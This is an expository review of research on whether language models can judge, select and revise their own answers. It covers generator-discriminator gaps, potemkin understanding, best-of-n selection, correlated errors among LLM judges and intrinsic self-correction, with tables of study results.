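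In the first test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers for 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference, then tried to select the right answer from a list. Crowd workers did the same selection task and rated both the models' answers and human-written ones. On ten of the datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at selecting the right one. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

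Midjourney had four tries at drawing a picture from each written description. Models from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families then had to choose which of two pictures matched a description. Each of the four columns is a different set of descriptions.

| Task | COCO | PaintSkill | T2ICompBench | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney draws a matching picture | 85.0% | 80.4% | 71.2% | 62.6% |
| Best CLIP or OpenCLIP model picks the match | 87.5% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
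| People pick the match | 92.9% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 100% |

The models were less accurate than people at picking pictures, as the hypothesis predicts, but more accurate than Midjourney was at drawing them. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that the average person would draw worse than Midjourney. One model drew the pictures and others judged them, so the table can't show whether a model recognizes its own output.

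In the second test, models answered questions about generated output. For summarization, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the summary that fit the article. Human raters removed the faulty articles before the questions were asked, but both models still made frequent mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately. On 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures, people were right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. The best small image models scored 85% to 93%, and the chatbot Bard scored 56% to 74%.

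West and colleagues assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not measure this either. Some of the mistakes in their separate set of hand-picked examples are also debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story in which two friends build the walls and roof of a house and a third does the plumbing. It then answered that the story suggests the plumbing came after the walls. They marked this wrong because builders normally put the plumbing in first, but GPT-4's answer is a fair reading of the story.

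The pattern often reversed when the task had exact constraints, with GPT-4 better at checking whether its text met them than at meeting them. One prompt, for example, asked for a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

The scores for writing and choosing in the first test are hard to compare. Raters could accept many different written answers, but only one option on the list counted as right, and the model had not necessarily produced anything like it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, put the two abilities on one scale. They sampled several answers from a model and scored one picked at random. Then they showed the same answers to the model, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice with the same metric:

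DG-DIFF = score of the chosen answer − score of the random answer

This resembles the generator-discriminator gap, except that the model compares the answers directly. A model that chooses blindly gets zero on average.

They tested 14 models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (MT-Bench). The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models, first for a random answer and then for the chosen one.

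| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 59.6 → 60.9 | 58.8 → 55.4 | 61.1 → 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

The models' choices beat a random pick by a statistically significant margin in only two cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the base version of LLaMA-2 70B, both on TriviaQA. On average, their choices scored 0.8 points worse than a random pick on GSM8K and 1.0 worse on TriviaQA. Without LLaMA-2 7B, the TriviaQA average would be a gain of 0.2 points. The strongest models mostly had small gains.

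The gains are small partly because GPT-4 Turbo was already right on 93.6% of the arithmetic problems, which left little room to improve. Jiang and colleagues also scored a model's choice as the worst candidate whenever it was not in the required format. If that happened 5% of the time to a model with 45% accuracy, it could lower the model's score by up to 2.25 points. The small negative values therefore don't show that a model tends to choose wrong answers over correct ones, though a loss of 16.9 points is far too large for this penalty to explain.

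Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining is partly responsible, because predicting the next token is more like generating than like choosing. They tested Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two models pretrained largely by filling in missing stretches of text. Choosing raised these models' accuracy by 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This fits the explanation, but the researchers point out that the two models also differ from the others in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

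### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus, so a few well-chosen questions expose the misunderstanding. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If a model answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

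In one study, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. After defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples, while guessing would misclassify 50%. They also failed on 40% of the examples they had to write and 40% of those they had to edit. The published error rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling but mistakenly halves the other two rates as well.

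In another test, nine models wrote true and false examples of each concept and then, in a new prompt, judged whether each one was an example. Before the reported scores were doubled, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

A contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which of the two steps went wrong. In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly recognizes that they don't. The error is in the writing rather than the judgment, the opposite of the third-cousins case. The self-contradiction rate counts both kinds of error, so it can't be read as the share of good answers that a model fails to recognize.

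The third-cousins case comes from another test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them, planted subtle errors in copies of the answers, and graded both versions. On average, 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Reasoning gave no clear advantage here. The rate was 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long reasoning first. An unexpected grade can again have several causes, such as a wrong original answer, a planted change that did not make the answer wrong, or bad grading.

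### Does poor judgment show a lack of understanding?

A model's ability to recognize the right answer also depends on the wrong answers offered with it. When West and colleagues mixed the right summary of a news article with summaries of unrelated articles, GPT-4 always found it. With subtly wrong summaries, its accuracy fell to 19%. People stayed accurate in both versions, so the harder task alone doesn't explain the drop. But people had written the right summaries, while GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong ones from source text in which the researchers had swapped a name or two, so part of the drop could reflect GPT-4's preference for its own style.

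Jiang and colleagues instead made the wrong options easier to rule out. On TriviaQA, they replaced a model's wrong answers with right answers to other questions, and models then did much better at choosing the right answer than at generating it. The models could recognize a right answer, but not reliably among their own plausible mistakes. That is a serious weakness in a model that has to check its own work, but a much narrower one than not understanding the answer.

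The prompt can also make either generating or choosing easier. A prompt for choosing has to include all the candidates, so it is longer than the original question, and the model has to reply with a label. Jiang and colleagues found that changing the order of the candidates or scoring each one separately made little difference. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples, or adding written reasoning, did not make the LLaMA-2 Chat models consistently better at choosing than at generating. Candidate order and a badly worded prompt therefore probably don't explain their main result, although the experiments did not rule out an effect of prompt length.

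Mancoridis and colleagues compare models with people but did not test people on their tasks, so nobody knows how often a person who can define a concept correctly would fail them. The LessWrong post objects to the comparison because students memorize definitions they can't apply, and some people can give examples of a concept but can't define it. Its author still doubts that people would do as badly as the models, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly.

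In philosophy, *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as having a mental model of how something works, but notes that such a model can be partly tacit and that some reliable skills don't depend on one. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that people learn many ways of reasoning by imitating others, not by starting from principles. If so, someone can act correctly without being able to judge or explain the act, and failing to judge it correctly doesn't prove that they understood nothing.

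When a person answers a question well, we usually infer that they could also judge similar answers. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that this inference was often unreliable for the models studied.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

West and colleagues tested models from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated their full comparison with people on models from 2025 or 2026. The models in *Self-[In]Correct* date from 2024 or earlier. The closest later evidence is the 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, in which 37 models also gained little from judging their own answers.

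Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested newer models for potemkin understanding in *PotARCin*, using ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few examples. The models wrote the rule as a program, judged whether new pairs of grids followed it, and made a pair of their own. Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings. The table covers only puzzles for which the model's program was correct.

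| Model | Pairs misjudged | Own pairs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 of 3,185 (2.8%) | 113 of 639 (17.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154 of 3,365 (4.6%) | 50 of 672 (7.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 196 of 2,955 (6.6%) | 100 of 591 (16.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 202 of 2,705 (7.5%) | 96 of 542 (17.7%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 419 of 2,520 (16.6%) | 113 of 504 (22.4%) |

So newer models still misapply rules they have stated correctly, but all five failed more often at producing a pair than at judging one. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because about 71% of the pairs to be judged were wrong and a model could do fairly well by rejecting every pair. Beger and colleagues put more weight on the finding that when the program was right and a different answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. But a wrong verdict almost has to contradict a correct program, so we learn little from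 this figure beyond what the error rates already show.

Models still have trouble rejecting hard distractors. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people had made, but no more than about 3% of any other kind. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of the human-made wrong grids. Some of these acceptances may not be real mistakes, since a puzzle's few examples can fit more than one rule.

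In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) again tested whether models agree with themselves, using ten models and 491 concepts. Without the correction for chance, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted as valid 93% to 98% of the examples they had written. The researchers acknowledge that a model that tends to say yes would also score well on this test. The improvement over the 2025 results may not come from the newer models, because the concepts and prompts had changed and GPT-4o now also agreed with itself almost perfectly on several similar tests.

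Agreement was also a poor sign of reliability in a medical comparison. Models whose own answers agreed more often repeated more of the mistakes physicians had identified, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in medical knowledge. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict where the model would make those mistakes.

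## Choosing among several answers: the model itself or another as judge

Asking a model the same question many times helps only if at least one of its answers is right and some method selects that answer. Coverage, the share of questions for which the model gives at least one right answer, is the highest score any selection method can reach, and most methods fall well short of it.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models judge their own samples better after seeing several of them. They also found that keeping only the answers a model rated more likely true than false raised accuracy more for larger models. They suggested that judging improves faster than answering as models grow. But they compared answers across a whole test, so part of this benefit may come from spotting easy questions.

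### Coverage rises while selection stalls

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. To estimate coverage for a smaller number k, they took all N samples for a problem, counted the C right ones, and computed the chance that a random set of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong samples) / (ways to choose k from all N)

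If two of ten samples are right, a random set of three has a 53% chance of including a right one (1 − 56/120). Coverage is the average of this chance over all problems.

On MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Three methods were tested for choosing among the samples: majority vote, the scores of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of them was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

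Majority voting stalls when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer makes up 1% of the samples and a wrong one 30%, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A reward model could in principle find the rare right answer, unless the generating model reached it by luck through nonsensical reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked for this by hand in 105 solutions that reached the right answer to school arithmetic problems. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, and most of the solutions to the hardest problems were also sound, so a better judge would usually have had valid reasoning to identify.

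When a program selects the answer, higher coverage means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by the software's own tests. These tests are imperfect, and for 11.3% of the problems they produced inconsistent results on the same solution.

### How well a model picks from its own answers

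Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested two models from 2026 on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples per problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but when it chose among its own answers it picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the headroom. If headroom means coverage minus the accuracy of a single answer, b, we can work out where the model started:

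(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36, so b ≈ 34.7

Choosing among its own answers raised the model's accuracy from about 35% to 42%. The "cliff" is the remaining 13 points between that accuracy and coverage. The generation-verification gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is about +7 points here, so the model is a useful judge of its own answers.

Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Majority voting did not close the gap between coverage and selection either, which Jain attributes to the variety of answers to these problems. He also argues that the gap widens with ability, because the model that was better at generating had the larger gap. But this is a single comparison between two models, and a model with more coverage can leave a larger gap even if it recovers a larger share of its headroom.

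A study from the previous year reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose among its own answers as follows:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to a problem.
2. It checks each solution up to 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The share of yes verdicts is the solution's score.
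3. If the three best solutions score within five percentage points of each other and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The solution that wins the most pairings is the final choice.

The table gives the number of problems solved. LiveBench is a collection of mathematics and logic problems. The last column shows Jain's measure for these results.

| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Model's choice | Coverage | Headroom recovered |
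|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 70% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 59% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 46% |

The two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. One model recovered 46% to 70% of its headroom with thousands of checks per problem, and the others recovered 36% and 43% of theirs with eight samples. The 70% figure comes from only 15 problems, and each figure in the table comes from a single run.

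Self-verification was most impressive where the right answer was rare. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave 1. The model scored the right solution 0.98 and the most common wrong answer 0.36, so it chose correctly, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 1. However, another wrong answer scored 0.76, so a slightly noisier judge might have chosen it.

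Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure cost about $650 per AIME problem at the time, or about $200 if the model first discarded the least promising solutions. Single checks were much less reliable. The researchers took problems on which their search had gone wrong and gave other models a right and a wrong solution to each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6% of the right solutions and 77.5% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accepted all of the right ones and 31.2% of the wrong ones. Gemini had already had trouble with these solutions, so the error rates on ordinary ones are probably lower.

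Comparing answers directly seems to help more than scoring each one separately. Without the final comparisons, Gemini solved 457 of the MATH problems, fewer than by majority vote. The step where two solutions disagree shows the judge where to look for an error. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on such comparisons. The model rates two of its own solutions side by side, each from 1 to 10, and a solution's score is its share of wins, with each win weighted by the difference in ratings. A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 6/9, and a win by 6 to 5 only 1/9.

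Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, so the software doesn't compare them all. It first compares every solution with a few others, then pairs solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. This takes 16 to 48 comparisons. With open models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the method raised accuracy on programming and mathematics by up to 10% over scoring each solution separately. In 2024 tests by Jiang and colleagues, models gained almost nothing from comparing their own answers, so the benefit may depend on newer models, the repeated pairwise comparisons, or both.

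### Another model as judge

Jain also tried outside judges. A stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the solver's own choices, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more solved and two fewer, differences that could easily be luck. If exactly one of two equally good judges is right on each of three problems, the same judge will be right on all three a quarter of the time.

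Larger tests also suggest that the judge's strength matters. Zhao and colleagues had the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to 200 LiveBench Math problems. Flash picked correct answers to 119 of them, while Pro picked correct answers to 135 when it judged itself. Song and colleagues had four sizes of the base model Qwen-2 judge each other's answers to school arithmetic problems, reasoning in words before giving a score. The table shows the generation-verification gap in percentage points.

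| Solver | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.64 | +2.36 | +5.06 | +21.60 |
| 1.5B | +0.10 | +2.78 | +3.79 | +15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | +1.55 | +1.97 | +5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | +0.67 | +1.04 | +2.28 |

Larger judges help more, but larger solvers benefit less, partly because their mistakes are harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that smaller models' samples were easier for models of every size to judge.

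Lu and colleagues asked whether it also matters if the judge is a different kind of model. On average, the verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. More accurate models also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families.

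Part of this pattern would appear even if family made no difference. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, while its cross-family average includes many weaker ones. In the Qwen-2 table, where all the models belong to one family, the average gap is 1.9 points when a model judges itself and 4.3 when it judges another size. The 72B judge's large gains on weak solvers outweigh the weak judges' losses on strong solvers. The difference between judging other models in the same family and judging models from other families is better evidence of a family effect, since both groups include solvers of several sizes. But the solvers from other families may still be weaker or stronger than those from the judge's own.

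Lu and colleagues also measured how closely the judge's own solutions resembled the solver's on the same problems, by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. The researchers conclude that judges favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Another possibility is that two accurate models write similar solutions because both are usually right, and that an accurate solver's few mistakes are hard for any judge to catch. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare pairs of models with the same accuracy but different similarity.

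### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from another company is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the solver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

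The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. If one is especially tempting, models with nothing in common will also agree on it. For someone choosing a judge, though, the effect of the agreement matters more than the reason for it. Suppose a solver and a judge are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 18% of the solver's wrong answers, and 90% of the answers it accepts are right. With 33% agreement, it would accept 10% of the wrong answers, and 94% of the answers it accepts would be right. In reality, both models also tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, they overestimated the accuracy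 of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a vote between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 models that answered legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

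Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much a panel of judges is worth when its errors overlap. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, picked the better of two responses. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Among six leading models, those from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other.

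Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels in the test's answer key. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is counted as making the same error, which affects accurate judges most. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed their estimate for the ten open judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would affect them much less.

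More independence among judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. Adding five small open models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, about the safety of responses, the eleven did better than the three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

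Many weak judges can do very well together if the better ones get more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes Weaver, a system that combined 33 open judges and reward models, none much larger than the solver. The solver, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 100 answers to each question on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy.

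| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

Weaver recovered 82% of the headroom, while self-verification did slightly worse than taking the first answer. Weaver needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the solver is right. It then estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, assuming their mistakes are independent.

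If that assumption is false, the method's estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the answers are right, and each of two judges accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same answer 34% of the time, and the method correctly estimates their error rates. If they always make the same mistakes, both accept the same answer 50% of the time, and the method, using this pair alone, would estimate both error rates as zero. In the experiments, adding judges helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver's high accuracy shows that its 33 judges differed enough for the method to work on these tests, but it could fail with a panel of very similar judges.

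### Do larger models judge themselves better?

Song and colleagues found that the relative gap in base models grows with training computation, which fits the trend that Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022. Lu and colleagues found no such trend among 21 post-trained models. More accurate models gained no more from judging their own answers than less accurate ones, and two families of reasoning models, Qwen3 and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing.

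Post-training seems to be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but they became more useful for judging other families' answers.

The two studies also used different measures. If a solver's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and the benefit of filtering its answers falls from 4 points to 2, the relative gap rises from 8% to 20%, because it is the benefit divided by the solver's error rate. The verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues report, falls by half. When the Qwen-2 models judged their own answers, the absolute gap did not grow steadily with model size either.

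Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by the DeepSeek-trained models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A phrase count can't show whether the checking changed any answers. The two families that check most are also the most accurate, so they had fewer errors to catch. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the gain from a separate check returns when a model stops checking itself.

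Training may also shrink the gap by making a model's samples more alike. If all the samples for a question agree, a judge has nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted as correct, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The share of questions with at least one right answer among many samples also fell, which suggests that the models were losing rare right answers. These base models had no special training to check their work, so the gap can disappear without such training.

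The best models of 2026 show a similar lack of variety on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, leading models gave the same answer in all five samples for 89% to 97% of the questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer every time. Taking a majority vote of five samples instead of the first answer corrected GPT-5 on only 18 of 1,037 questions, though it never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

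On harder problems, a model's sampled answers still differ, and self-verification can still help. GPT-5.4-mini gained about seven points on AIME by choosing among its own answers. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that some reasoning models seem bad at judging their own work partly because researchers ask them about one answer at a time, as Lu and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues also cut off solutions at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer. Because reasoning models write at length, this probably removed many of the problems they find hardest, where a second check may have helped most.

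## Revising an answer without outside feedback

A model can revise a single answer instead of choosing among many. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction if the model relies only on its own abilities. Revising with a web search, a calculator, program output, or comments from a person or another model is a different procedure, because each of these can give the model new information. An oracle label, which experimenters supply to show whether an answer is correct, can also do this.

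Two 2023 methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, made revision popular. Both use a loop in which the model answers, writes feedback on its answer, and answers again with that feedback in the prompt. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter won't come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and got 9 bags and $18. When the researchers asked it to find problems with this answer, it wrongly rejected the figure of 0.75, which the question gives, but then reached the correct answer of 12 bags and $24.

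### The results from 2023

Huang and colleagues ran this loop for up to two rounds on school arithmetic (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). They gave GPT-4 a random 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With oracle labels |
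|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Without labels, no model scored higher after revising its answers than it had at first. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them.

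The wording of the request made a large difference for some models. With the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K after two rounds, and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a loss of one question out of 200 on each. With the same prompt, Llama-2 70B fell from 62% to 41.5% on GSM8K. Revision helped neither model, but the size of the loss depended on the model as well as the prompt.

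### Why earlier studies had reported gains

Huang and colleagues traced the earlier successes to three experimental flaws. One was that some studies, including Reflexion, used oracle labels to stop revising as soon as the answer was right. This kept revision from turning a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall.

On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing benefits from such a rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached by revising. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, compared with 85.5% by revising.

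Another flaw was comparing a method that uses many responses with one that uses fewer. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers before answering again. With nine responses from GPT-3.5, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

The remaining flaw was an unclear first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required. The feedback step then pointed out the missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first answer included 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

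### The break-even condition

Revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, the fix rate the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the spoil rate the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × spoil rate

This is positive only if:

fix rate / spoil rate > a / (1 − a)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derived this condition independently. At 50% accuracy, the fix rate only has to exceed the spoil rate. At 75% it has to be more than 3 times as high, at 95% more than 19 times, and at GPT-4's 95.5% more than 21 times.

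Reitich applied this to GPT-4's results on GSM8K. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 questions right at first and 183 after one revision. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so revision fixed at most nine and spoiled between eight and 17 right ones. Even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling ten of the 191 right answers would have lowered the score. When oracle labels kept right answers from being changed, the score rose to 195, so revision must have fixed exactly four wrong answers.

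Revision can therefore raise a model's accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that on three difficult tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones when using Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. If those rates held everywhere, revision would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 67% but lower an accuracy of 95% to about 90%. The break-even accuracy is 40.8 / (40.8 + 7.5), or 84.5%.

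Yang, Zhang and colleagues show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) that if both rates stay constant across rounds, repeated revision brings accuracy toward the same limit from any starting point. This limit equals the break-even accuracy. They call it an upper bound, but a model that starts above it falls toward it. With Claude's rates, a model that starts at 95% would be at about 86% after three rounds. Oracle labels make the spoil rate zero, so the limit becomes 100% for any model that fixes some of its wrong answers.

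The rates at which revision makes correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct differ between questions. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, five models without long reasoning revised 342 correct answers into wrong ones and fixed 233 wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, as would be expected if the models had more correct answers to begin with on easier questions. In 70% of the cases where revision made a correct answer wrong, the model had criticized something that was correct.

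Stronger models may also look worse at self-correction because the mistakes they still make are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to revise their wrong answers to 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The last column gives the highest spoil rate at which revision would not lower accuracy.

| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Highest affordable spoil rate |
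|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 1.1% |

DeepSeek gave only 30 wrong answers, so the difference in fix rates could be chance. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes. The evidence for this is thin, because the models classified their own errors. Whatever the explanation, the last column shows that revision would lower DeepSeek's accuracy if it spoiled more than about one right answer in a hundred.

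### Finding a mistake and fixing it

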